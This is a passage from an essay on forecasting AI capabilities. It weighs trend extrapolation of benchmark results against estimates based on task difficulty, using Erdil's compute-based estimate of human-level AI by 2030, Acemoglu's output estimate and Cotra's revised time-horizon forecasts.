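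This method suits language models better than AI as a whole, because a common factor explains most of the variation in language models' test scores. It would make little sense to use progress in self-driving cars to estimate progress in protein prediction.

Gains can also carry over between parts that seemed unrelated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's results for its model Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. The model beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and it could also control real robots on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for. A forecaster who had fitted a separate robotics curve only to purpose-built systems would have had no reason to expect this.

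The evidence so far is mixed on whether training on problems that a computer can check also improves judgement. If it does, separate curves will be too pessimistic about judgement tasks, but if it doesn't, a single curve dominated by programming and mathematics will be far too optimistic about them. A sensible forecast would include both possibilities and change their weights as graded results come in.

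### Extrapolation and reasoning from difficulty

Forecasters need some existing results to extrapolate a curve. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation often works best for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but fails for tasks it can barely do or can't do at all. For those, he recommends estimating the task's difficulty from the computing power the human brain needs for it, the amount of training data that exists, and the resources needed to tell good attempts from bad.

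His examples of failed extrapolation are persuasive. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, which deep learning soon disproved. Economists later described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, just before systems that write text and draw pictures became dominant. A well-known 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

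Erdil makes the same complaint about Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that 20% of work is exposed to language models, that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, and that doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives about 0.7%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of 2024's models, but the calculation holds the exposed share of work fixed at 20%, and a new ability would change that share.

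Reasoning from difficulty also has weak points, as Erdil's estimate for human-level AI shows. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years of life. Training leading models had already taken more than that, but developers lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. Erdil assumed that AI developers had used up to 10³⁰ operations so far and would use a thousand times more by the end of the decade. If the amount required is equally likely to fall within any of the fifteen powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, covering the first three gives a 20% chance of success by 2030. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the chance should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

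That answer depends mostly on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation would give 50%. Nobody knows where between those limits the right number lies, so the estimate is more useful for showing that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility than for giving its probability.

The approach has done better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to come before perception and movement, because evolution has had far longer to refine the brain's methods for seeing and moving. METR's figures from four months later fit this. Horizons doubled every three months on contest mathematics and every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

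Extrapolation can also go wrong where Erdil trusts it most. Ajeya Cotra, author of *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, and within two months raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She expected the right kind of progress but misjudged its speed, which is a smaller mistake than leaving programming off the list altogether.

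The two methods therefore suit different parts of one forecast. Success at monitoring training runs has been measured over time, so a forecaster can extend the curve. There is little such data on coming up with research ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. A forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from those two reports, and has to ask instead how long it takes to learn whether an idea was good, how many examples a model could learn from, and whether cheaper experiments would shorten the wait.
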